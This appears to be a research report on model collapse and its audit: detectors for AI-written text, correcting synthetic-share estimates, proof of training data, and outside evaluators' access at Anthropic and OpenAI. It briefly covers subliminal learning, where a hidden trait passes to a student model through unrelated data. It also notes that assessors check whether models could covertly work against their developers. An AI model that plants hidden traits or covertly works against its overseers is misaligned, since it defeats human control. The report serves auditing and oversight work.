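Stylistic quirks can provide similar clues. Rawat and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual Unicode characters, and that models trained on o1's text predict that text better with those characters than with plain codes in their place. The gap was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four such models, but it was also 0.037 for a Google Gemma 3 model that they had no reason to think had learned from o1. They treat the gap as a clue that needs other evidence to support it.

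A rare combination of habits would be more convincing. OpenAI found that its models mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, as well as goblins and gremlins. If a rival's model had overused the same words before anyone wrote about the habit, coincidence would have been unlikely. OpenAI published the list in April 2026, so a model could now also learn the habit from news stories.

A model can pick up a habit without training on model-written text. A reward signal started the goblin habit, and two companies whose human raters like the same phrases could end up with similar models even if neither trained on the other's text.

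### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire a habit from text that shows no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Although the sequences contained no reference to cats, a student model fine-tuned on them sometimes showed a preference for cats. The effect appeared reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and other researchers have reproduced it with a small Gemma model.

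Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same base model or from closely matched ones. This makes subliminal learning a poor explanation for a habit shared by two unrelated companies' models. It is more plausible within one company that fine-tunes several versions of the same base model on each other's outputs. Such a company might not be able to remove a habit by removing every text that mentions it from the training data.

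The later paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, ordinary full training may not produce the effect. The results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 can't confirm this or rule it out, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### Detected models that had improved

Many of the models in these detection experiments performed well by ordinary measures. Wu and colleagues made sure that their classifiers trained on synthetic data performed about as well as those trained on human data. Sander and colleagues' model averaged 15.8 on four tests after fine-tuning with no watermarked text and 15.7 when all the text was watermarked. In Rawat and colleagues' experiments, one small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test rose from 39.8 to 53.4 after it was trained on 1,000 answers by gpt-oss. They had discarded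 five of their 24 student models because they didn't improve, so their sample overstates the benefits of distillation, but it shows that training on synthetic data can improve a model while leaving clear traces.

These scores don't measure rare content, so some of the models may have lost part of the tail. Proof that they were trained on synthetic data doesn't show whether this happened. Such proof would also barely change the estimated chance of collapse for a frontier model. Suppose we already think there is a 95 percent chance that a model's developer used synthetic data, and a 5 percent chance that the model is in early collapse. Collapse requires synthetic data by definition, so certainty about the data raises the chance of collapse to $0.05/0.95$, or about 5.3 percent.

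## How can a training set be tested for synthetic text?

An auditor with access to a developer's training data can inspect it directly instead of inferring its contents from the model's answers. But web pages rarely have labels showing whether a model wrote them, so the auditor still has to estimate how much of the text is synthetic. To test whether that text does any harm, someone has to train models with and without it and compare them.

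### Detecting AI-written documents

Many detectors use a language model's probabilities. Language models mostly write text that other language models find likely, so unusually low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote a document. The subject matters too, since any model will find an article about an obscure ritual harder to predict than a weather report. Binoculars, an open detector, corrects for this by running two closely related models on the document and computing

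$$B(x) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}(x)}{\log \mathrm{XPPL}(x)}.$$

The numerator measures how improbable the document is under one of the models. The denominator measures how improbable one model's predictions for the same document are under the other model, and it tends to be higher for difficult subjects. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the document.

He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, used Binoculars to find websites that consist mostly of AI-written prose. They cite a test in which it missed 4 percent of AI texts that were 256 tokens long and 20 percent of those that were 128 tokens long. Binoculars can also mislabel human text as AI-written if its reference models memorised that text in training, as happened with a website that hosts the Bible. It hardly works outside English. Visokay and colleagues found that it detected only 15.1 percent of the non-English AI texts in a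 benchmark.

Open detectors also miss much of the text from the newest models, so He and Govindan treat their counts of AI-written websites as lower bounds. They found that a commercial detector would catch these sites but cost over 300 times as much.

Pooling documents from the same source makes detection more accurate. When He and Govindan judged each site by a single page, they missed up to 15.2 percent of the AI-written sites in nine out of ten trials. With 15 pages per site, this fell to 1.5 percent, and the share of human sites they wrongly flagged fell from 0.70 to 0.12 percent. An auditor who has the web addresses could also pool pages by site, though a site-level label is not very informative for a site that mixes human and AI pages.

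The auditor also has to decide whether human text polished by an LLM counts as synthetic. The classifier flagged at most three of 328 sites with such text in any trial. That may suit a study of collapse, since a polished page keeps the facts of its human original, but the classifier would report a lower share of synthetic text than a detector that also counts edited text.

### Correcting the synthetic share

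The share of documents that a detector flags is usually not the share that is synthetic. Let $\pi$ be the true synthetic share, $s$ the detector's sensitivity (the fraction of synthetic documents it catches) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the fraction of human documents it flags). The flagged share is then

$$F = s\pi + f(1-\pi).$$

Suppose 10 percent of a corpus is synthetic and the detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. It flags 9 percent of the corpus correctly and 4.5 percent wrongly, or 13.5 percent in total, so people wrote a third of the flagged documents. An auditor who knows both error rates can solve for the true share:

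$$\pi = \frac{F-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.135-0.05}{0.90-0.05} = 0.10.$$

The same 13.5 percent leads to very different estimates if the error rates are different.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Estimated synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 5% | 18.9% |
| 30% | 5% | 34.0% |
| 90% | 2% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 8% | 6.7% |

An auditor can measure the false-positive rate $f$ on documents from before ChatGPT, provided that human writing hasn't changed much since. Sensitivity $s$ is harder to measure because it requires known AI texts that resemble those in the corpus. An auditor can't collect such texts without knowing which models and prompts produced the ones in the corpus. Checking more documents reduces the sampling error in $F$ but doesn't help the auditor estimate $s$ or $f$.

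Small shares are especially hard to measure. If 0.1 percent of the corpus were synthetic, the detector in the example would flag 5.085 percent of it, compared with 5 percent if none were. The auditor would have to know the false-positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point to tell these cases apart.

Visokay and colleagues estimate false-positive rates from crawls made before 2022, separately by language, domain type, text length and centrality. They estimate sensitivity from four benchmarks of labelled text. Their model carries the uncertainty in these rates into the final estimate, which is 22.9 to 24.4 percent for August 2026. That range still depends on how well the benchmarks represent the models people now use.

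An auditor of training data would also convert the synthetic share of documents into a share of tokens. If 10 percent of documents are synthetic and they are twice as long as the human ones, they contain about 18 percent of the tokens.

Another approach estimates the share of AI text in the whole corpus without classifying individual documents. The auditor measures how often words occur in known human text and known AI text, then finds the mixture of the two that best fits the corpus. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) applied a whole-corpus method to peer reviews. At the machine-learning conference ICLR, the estimated share rose from 1.6 percent before ChatGPT to 10.6 percent afterwards. The 1.6 percent is presumably mostly error, so it roughly indicates the method's accuracy. This approach also needs examples of AI text, so text from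 unfamiliar models remains a problem.

### A score for a whole corpus

*SynthSentry* proposes a test that needs no examples of AI text. It measures how far a corpus differs from older human writing:

1. Calculate three statistics for each document. The first is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. The second is how steeply the frequencies of short word sequences fall from common to rare. The third is how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the document is. In synthetic text, the first and third should be lower and the second steeper.
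2. Average each statistic over the documents, leaving out the extremes, and express the results relative to a reference sample of human text from before generative AI was widespread.
3. Combine the three averages, written as a vector $v$, into a single distance from the reference average $\mu$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the statistics vary together in human text:

$$D = \sqrt{(v-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)}.$$

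4. Draw many random samples from a separate pool of human text, calculate $D$ for each, and set the threshold so that only 5 percent exceed it. This kind of repeated resampling is called a bootstrap.

Including the matrix $\Sigma$ prevents related deviations from being counted twice. Suppose two of the statistics have a correlation of 0.8 in human text. If each is two standard deviations above its mean in human text, the distance is 2.1. If one is two standard deviations above and the other two below, the distance is 6.3, because that combination is rare in human text.

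A large distance shows that a corpus is unusual, but not necessarily because it contains synthetic text. An exceptionally rich vocabulary would also increase the distance, and filtering can too. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) found that passages from seven open training sets can be told apart fairly reliably, even though all seven come from Common Crawl. The datasets' creators extracted, filtered and deduplicated the pages differently. An auditor should therefore put the reference sample through the developer's own filters before comparing it with the training set.

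The method ranked synthetic documents above human ones 82 to 96 percent of the time, depending on which of four small models wrote the synthetic documents. *SynthSentry* presents this as a test on unseen generators because it removed the related model from the scoring panel for three of the four generators. Each comparison used only 12 human and 12 synthetic documents, and repeating it with a different random seed changed the result by 5 to 15 percentage points.

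Legal contracts and clinical notes are a harder test because people write them in repetitive language. The next table shows how often the method wrongly flagged human text when the target rate was 5 percent. The simple threshold comes from the same 15 documents that set the reference, and the bootstrap threshold comes from 100 others.

| Type of text | Simple threshold | Bootstrap threshold |
|---|---|---|
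| Legal contracts | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Clinical notes | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Source code | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| General web prose | 10.0% | 4.4% |

The bootstrap clearly improves the threshold, but each figure is based on only 90 test results. The researchers also generated the legal and clinical texts from templates, so these texts vary less than real contracts and notes. They took the code from their own project and replaced the three language models with a cheaper substitute.

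Combining the statistics wasn't shown to help either. In a test on repetitive sentences the researchers had written themselves, vocabulary alone tracked the synthetic share more closely (rank correlation 0.969) than the combined score did (0.930). The combined score might do better than vocabulary alone on more fluent AI text. The researchers also never trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output. All their synthetic text came from templates or from sampling a model once, so the results don't show whether the score can tell a collapsing model's text from other AI text.

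*SynthSentry* also tested whether removing the highest-scoring parts of a contaminated corpus improves a model trained on it. The researchers mixed eight invented facts into a corpus that was 70 percent synthetic and fine-tuned a small model on it. Without any filtering, the model recalled seven or eight of the facts, so recall could barely improve. Removing three quarters of the corpus also deleted some of the facts, and recall fell to five or six.

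On one processor core, the three scoring models take 3,674 to 7,047 hours per billion tokens, although graphics processors would presumably be much faster. An auditor could score a random sample to estimate how contaminated the training set is, but a developer filtering the set would have to score all of it.

### Resampling by detector score

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, use a detector to decide how often a document enters the training set. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, to estimate the probability $q_i$ that a machine wrote document $i$. It was right 94.8 percent of the time on familiar kinds of text and 86.1 percent on unfamiliar ones, where GPT-4 had written the AI texts. They then draw documents at random with weights

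$$w_i = \frac{(1-q_i)^b}{\sum_j (1-q_j)^b}, \qquad b \approx 7.5.$$

The exponent is so large that a document with a 10 percent probability of being synthetic is about 84 times as likely to enter the training set as one with a 50 percent probability. The new set has 1.5 times as many documents as the original pool, and no document can appear more than ten times.

They tested this on GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and SmolLM2 with 360 million. The models continued passages from Wikipedia, and in each of nine rounds the researchers mixed these continuations with human text and fine-tuned the original model again. With equal amounts of human and synthetic text, models trained on the unweighted mixture got worse, while those trained on the resampled text stayed roughly stable. Final perplexity was 4.5 or 25.7 percent lower with resampling for GPT-2 and 1.5 or 2.5 percent lower for SmolLM2,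 depending on how the model sampled its text.

The resampled models even did better than models trained only on the human half. Drayson and colleagues take this as a sign that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. Longer training may explain part of the gain, because the resampled set was about three times as large as the human half.

The study doesn't measure rare facts or dialects, so it can't show whether resampling protects the tail. Resampling could harm the tail if the detector gives low weight to text from unusual groups of human writers. *SynthSentry* notes that non-native speakers' writing may be less varied and therefore easier to mistake for AI text.

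### FineWeb and the age of web crawls

Anyone can search an open training set for AI text and train models on the result. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a 15-trillion-token set that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, built from 96 Common Crawl collections.

Hugging Face's *FineWeb* checked for AI text in each web crawl by counting seven expressions that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency was roughly constant until the 14th week of 2023 and then rose steeply. People use these expressions too, and much AI text contains none of them, so the count can show a trend but not how much of the text is synthetic.

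The team also trained two models of 1.8 billion parameters on each crawl, 192 in all, using 27 billion tokens per model. Models trained on the most recent crawls scored well, so Hugging Face concluded that the synthetic text didn't seem to do drastic harm, at least in training runs of this size. But the crawls differ in more than their AI text, and some older ones produced much better models than others for reasons the team couldn't identify. Average scores are also a poor measure of the tail.

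### Records made when the data is created

A developer that generates training text knows which model wrote it and can record the model's version, the prompt, any human source text, the sampling settings and the number of tokens. It can also attach an identifier that stays with the document through every later stage. The developer can then count the synthetic share of that material directly, with no detector errors to correct. Once the text has been mixed into a larger set without labels, even the developer's own staff have to guess which documents are synthetic.

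Such records can't identify AI text that other people published on the web. For crawled pages, the most useful record is the date someone first saw the text, which can show that it predates ChatGPT.

Routine removal of duplicates can erase the date when a text was first crawled. In one experiment, Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, working from the newest to the oldest. This eliminated up to 90 percent of the text in the oldest crawls. A page from 2013 that was still online in 2023 could survive only as its 2023 copy. A developer that removes duplicates this way should copy the earliest date to the version it keeps, or an auditor will overestimate how much of the text could be synthetic.

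### Proof of training data

A developer's records are useful only if an auditor can trust them. The developer can make later changes detectable by publishing a cryptographic hash of its data, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. An auditor can then hash the files and compare the codes. A match proves that the files have not changed since the hash was published, but not that the developer trained its model on them.

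Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, try to close this gap. The developer gives the auditor the data, the training code and checkpoints saved during training. It also has to derive the random seed for the training run from the hashes of all the documents:

$$\text{seed} = H\big(H(d_1), H(d_2), \dots, H(d_a), r\big),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the documents and $r$ is a short random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. A developer that later swapped one document for another would get a different seed and a completely different order, which wouldn't match the checkpoints.

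To check the match, the auditor uses the fact that a model predicts a document especially well just after training on it. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the score is

$$M(d,W) = \bar{L}_{\text{held-out}}(W) - L(d,W),$$

the average loss on documents kept out of training minus the loss on $d$. This score should jump at the first checkpoint after the developer claims to have used $d$. Testing 1 percent of the documents this way adds about 1.3 percent to the cost of training. The auditor can also retrain short segments and compare the resulting weights with the next checkpoint, at extra cost.

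An auditor can't calculate a memorisation score for a document they have never seen, so retraining is necessary to catch hidden data. In one simulation, Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code amounting to 5 percent of one segment. Retraining the segment revealed the code, which the memorisation score had missed. A modest amount of hidden data in only a few segments could still go undetected.

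The method would show that a particular dataset produced a particular model, but not who wrote the documents. A developer could label a million AI-written pages as human and still pass every check. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist in advance, so it would miss a stage in which models learn from their own output.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 1 billion parameters and call it an opening proposal. No frontier developer appears to have published such a proof. The auditor would need hardware able to reproduce parts of the training run, and the developer would have to reveal its data, weights and code or agree to run the checks on a secure cluster.

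### Training matched models

The decisive test for harm is to train matched models with and without the suspected text and compare their tails. Penedo and colleagues used the same basic design to choose filters for FineWeb. They trained models of 1.71 billion parameters that were identical apart from their data, with two models for each version of the dataset. To test for collapse, an auditor or developer could adapt it as follows:

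1. Take a random sample of the training set.
2. Make a second version in which human text replaces the suspected documents, with the same subjects, languages and total length.
3. Train several models on each version for the same number of tokens, changing only the random seed within each group.
4. Compare how well the two groups predict rare facts, dialects and unusual phrasing in human text that neither group trained on.

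Replacing the suspected text with human text tests whether human text would have been better. A developer with no more human text may prefer to delete the suspected text and train on less data, which tests whether that text is better than nothing. The two tests can have opposite results, because synthetic text can be worse than human text but still better than no text.

The second step is much more reliable with good records than with a detector. In the earlier example, people wrote a third of the flagged documents, so removing everything flagged would also remove human text that happened to look artificial. About 1.2 percent of the remaining documents would still be synthetic.

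Measuring the tail is easier here than through an API, because testers who trained the models can read the probability of a rare answer directly instead of sampling hundreds of thousands of replies. But they need enough models to separate the effect of the data from chance. If the score on rare text varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, testers with two models per group can reliably detect only a difference of at least about $2.8\sigma$. Detecting a difference of $1\sigma$ takes about 16 models per group. Hugging Face's crawl models took a little over 300 GPU-hours each, so 32 models of that size would take about 10,000 GPU-hours.

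The choice of test matters just as much. Penedo and colleagues selected benchmarks on which small models give stable scores above chance, which tends to exclude questions about rare facts. They also measured perplexity on many kinds of text, where the results varied more. Training on FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb that keeps only pages a classifier rated as educational, raised the score on the MMLU knowledge test from 33 to 37 percent, but perplexity on tweets in African American English worsened from 247 to 575. These changes came from filtering, so a test for synthetic text has to apply the same filters to both versions it compares.

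One round of training also can't show whether models collapse over several rounds. To test that, the developer would have each group's models write the synthetic text for the next round, while the control group continued to receive human text.

Small models learn few rare facts from any data, so they may show no loss where a frontier model would. Training a frontier model twice would show whether this happens, but would roughly double the cost of the developer's most expensive training run. Repeating the test at several smaller sizes is cheaper. If the gap on rare text grows with each size, the developer has good reason to expect it in the full model.

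## Who can inspect a closed training pipeline, and on what terms?

Training matched models requires the developer's data, code and computers, so outsiders need the developer's permission or a legal order. Most independent researchers have neither and use closed models on the same terms as other customers. EU regulators have been able to demand documents since August 2026, and by November a few outside assessors had agreements to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. But these assessors mainly look for dangerous behaviour, and none of their announced assignments covers the loss of rare content.

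### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, and lets the auditor fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers material about the model, such as documents, training data, code and the developer's own test results. An auditor can have either the weights or this material without the other.

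The table applies these levels to model collapse. It splits outside-the-box access into three rows because a description of the data is much less useful than the data themselves.

| Access | Question it can answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: text outputs | Has a rare answer become less frequent since an earlier version? | The cause; small losses among the rarest answers |
| Grey-box: log-probabilities for text the auditor supplies | Does the model predict rare human writing worse than its predecessor did? | The cause |
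| White-box: weights of the base and finished models | Did the loss occur in pretraining or post-training, and can brief fine-tuning reverse it? | Which training data caused it |
| Documents about the training pipeline | How much synthetic data did the developer knowingly use, and at which stage? | Whether the documents are accurate; synthetic contamination |
| Training data and code | Roughly how much of the web text is AI-written, and how much older human text did the developer keep? | Whether the synthetic text did harm |
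| Data, code and computing power | Do matched models lose more rare content with the synthetic text than without it? | Whether a frontier model would show the same effect |

Fine-tuning helps an auditor tell lost knowledge from suppressed knowledge. Suppose a model no longer writes in a dialect but does so again after fine-tuning on 50 examples. If a similar model that never learned the dialect still writes it poorly after the same fine-tuning, the first model probably still had the knowledge in its weights.

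*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because a system's outputs are concrete evidence about it. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is not enough.

### Rules for independent researchers

Independent researchers have to follow the provider's terms of use. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms prohibited automated extraction of outputs, and Anthropic's prohibited automated access without an API key. Google's terms for the Gemini API prohibited attempts to extract the underlying data or models. All three companies also prohibited customers from using outputs to develop competing models. These clauses largely don't restrict the basic tests for lost content, but they could block some others.

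| Restriction | Probably still allowed | Possibly prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Automated collection | Large samples through the API | Large samples from the chat app |
| Reverse engineering and extraction | Counting how often an answer appears | Recovering training text, and perhaps membership inference |
| Training competing models on outputs | Saving answers to compare with a later version's | Training a model on the answers to see what the next generation would lose |

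A small research model would hardly compete with ChatGPT, but researchers can't be sure the provider will agree. They also risk losing their accounts, because someone who sends the same prompts several hundred thousand times looks much like a rival trying to distil the model. A suspension could end a comparison that was meant to run for years.

Companies enforce these rules against each other. According to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to its tools in August 2025 because OpenAI may have broken Anthropic's terms while training GPT models. The same month, the two companies published safety evaluations of each other's models. The dispute involved a direct competitor, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university group.

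Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect those researchers from losing their accounts. Their most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, a power Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. For research on collapse, the technical commitment probably matters more, because researchers are rarely sued for asking a model about dialects and obscure history.

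Companies don't seem to have adopted the proposal widely. Longpre and others were still asking for such protections a year later, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025).

Researcher access programmes mostly help with costs. OpenAI's programme has offered up to $1,000 in API credit, enough for about 100,000 answers at one cent each. Testing whether a one-in-10,000 answer has become half as common takes 940,000 answers across the two model versions. Credit also doesn't give researchers access to base models, retired versions or log-probabilities that the API withholds.

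### The EU's powers to inspect

In May 2026, European regulators still depended on companies to volunteer access to their newest models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that the Commission had not gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company.

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents and other information from providers of general-purpose models under Article 91 of the AI Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, which also lets it appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide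 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq describes two sets:

- One covered safety, security, independent evaluations of models and the monitoring of models already on the market.
- The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries or taken part in informal talks. It asked for those summaries and for an account of how the companies comply with copyright law.

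The Commission did not name the recipients of its information requests at first, but AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic among them. According to Mondaq's description, neither set of requests covered how much synthetic data a company had used.

The AI Office could probably ask providers about synthetic data as part of reviewing the technical documentation they must keep for it. That documentation covers the type and origin of the training data and how the provider cleaned and filtered it, in more detail than the public summary. But the Commission can only request information that it needs to check compliance with the Act. Without evidence of a broader danger, it would find it hard to justify investigating whether a model had lost regional vocabulary. Much of what a provider disclosed would also remain confidential.

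The Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Regulators could use the environments to compare two versions of a model under controlled conditions, but they would still need the training data to find out why the versions differed.

Employees and contractors can also anonymously report violations and answer follow-up questions through an AI Office inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An engineer could use it to report that a company had falsely stated in its public summary that it used no synthetic data. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate complaints channel, but the public's general complaints tool does not cover model providers' obligations.

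### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to have an external auditor or evaluator assess the signatories' safety practices. OpenAI describes this as a commitment to assessments of its "safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An audit could fit either description without measuring the share of synthetic text in a training set. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but these will help to detect collapse only if auditors can examine the composition of the training data.

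Anthropic has given the broader access so far. On 15 October it announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work there. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. It says customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. CNA's shorter article, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says Anthropic can redact these categories from METR's reports, so it isn't clear whether METR can see any of them.

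Neither report rules out access to training data. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives training information as an example of commercially sensitive material that Anthropic can't publish but wants evaluators to be able to use. METR may therefore be able to examine the data mixture, although it has announced no plan to look for collapse. The restriction on customer data could leave a gap, because chatbot conversations contain the model's own replies, so training on them is another way for model output to return to training.

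OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out the conditions of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will assess | Relevant material it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Checkpoints and "relevant training data" |
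| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and answers the model produced in training |
| Transluce | OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after post-training | Some models, with transcripts from earlier training runs |
| Goodfire | Problems during training runs | The insides of models |

Some of this access includes training data, but only as much as each assignment requires. The material METR receives may be the most useful for studying collapse, because the answers a model learns from in reinforcement learning are a form of synthetic data. An assessor with the answers from the whole run could measure whether they became less varied and compare this with the change in the finished model. METR's assignment, however, is to look for misbehaviour in them.

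Critics say OpenAI has not kept its promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on its approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

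An investigator of collapse would need those conversations because the records may not show that a folder labelled "web text" also contains model-written summaries, while the engineer who put them there would know. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks or technical difficulty, or to protect intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but those conditions come from Apollo's own announcement.

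### What evaluators can publish

Access is of limited use to the public if evaluators can't report what they find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

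The agreements announced since then give evaluators more freedom, but to different degrees. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can only require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public. But Anthropic is also developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. A university group that wanted to study collapse would probably start in that tier, since Anthropic applies the approval requirement to evaluators it hasn't worked with before.

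Apollo has to let OpenAI redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The same rule could seriously hinder a study of collapse, because it would cover unreleased base models.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a security hole. But nobody can exploit a model's loss of a dialect in the same way, and restoring the dialect might take a new training run, so a waiting period would need a fixed limit.

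METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows what remains possible under such restrictions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft internal review, Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the company's risk report that included five passages left out of the public one. METR went further for a report published in November 2026, spending about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

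Outsiders could not have established this from public documents, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and would help others go faster. A developer could raise the same objection to an audit of collapse if the synthetic data that made its model worse on rare content had also made it better at programming.

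### How experts inspect training data in copyright cases

Copyright lawsuits have allowed outsiders to search a frontier developer's training data against its wishes. In *The New York Times*'s case against OpenAI, OpenAI gave the newspaper's side two virtual machines, computers simulated in software, to search the data. The plaintiffs told the court in November 2024 that their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching it since the start of that month.

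The plaintiffs also reported that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and file names, so the plaintiffs couldn't use it to trace where their articles had gone. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested. Whoever was responsible, an auditor should keep results on a machine that the developer can't alter.

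Authors suing OpenAI in California agreed to stricter conditions. Their lawyers and experts could inspect the data at an OpenAI office, on a computer without an internet connection. They could take notes, but they couldn't copy training data into them or bring phones or cameras into the room.

Courts in such cases normally issue protective orders that restrict confidential material to the lawsuit. Experts can tell the court what they found, but the public sees only what remains after redaction. An expert for a newspaper looks for particular articles, whereas an auditor of collapse needs a random sample of all the training data and permission to run detectors on it. Court inspection shows that a developer can let an opponent's experts search its data without releasing it, but these inspections have produced no public estimate of how much of the data is synthetic.

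### Weighing the developers' objections

Developers' strongest argument is that an evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival even without copying any files. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include having employees watch evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second measure would hinder collapse research in particular. If two companies' models lose the same rare content, an auditor who has seen both training sets is best placed to find a common source. A waiting period between assignments would protect secrets and still allow that comparison.

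Privacy is a good reason to keep the data in place, but it doesn't rule out counting. In a remote query system, the auditor writes a question, the developer's computers run it on the data, and only a number comes back. Even a number can expose someone if the question is narrow enough, for example whether any document mentions a certain patient. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise. If one document can change a count by at most 1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of

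$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon},$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise is typically about 14 documents. This hides whether any one document is present but makes no practical difference to a count of several million AI-written pages. Each further question uses up some of the protection, so the auditor has to choose the questions carefully.

Copyright exposure is harder to remove. An auditor measuring the synthetic share of the training data doesn't need a list of books, but might notice pirated ones while sampling documents. The developer would reasonably worry that a court could later demand the auditor's notes. Requiring auditors to record only counts would reduce this risk, but it would also protect a developer that had broken the law.

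Casper and colleagues recommend combining technical, physical and legal safeguards to keep audits secure. A restricted interface can let an auditor run calculations on a model's weights without being able to copy them. To protect training data, a vetted auditor can inspect it in a secure room. These safeguards can fail, but developers already accept similar risks with their own employees.

OpenAI has also shown that a company can publish a sensitive measurement without the data behind it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the company disclosed how well its base models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed set of company code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The average loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and around 0.76 for a recent model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the disclosure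 helps competitors but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

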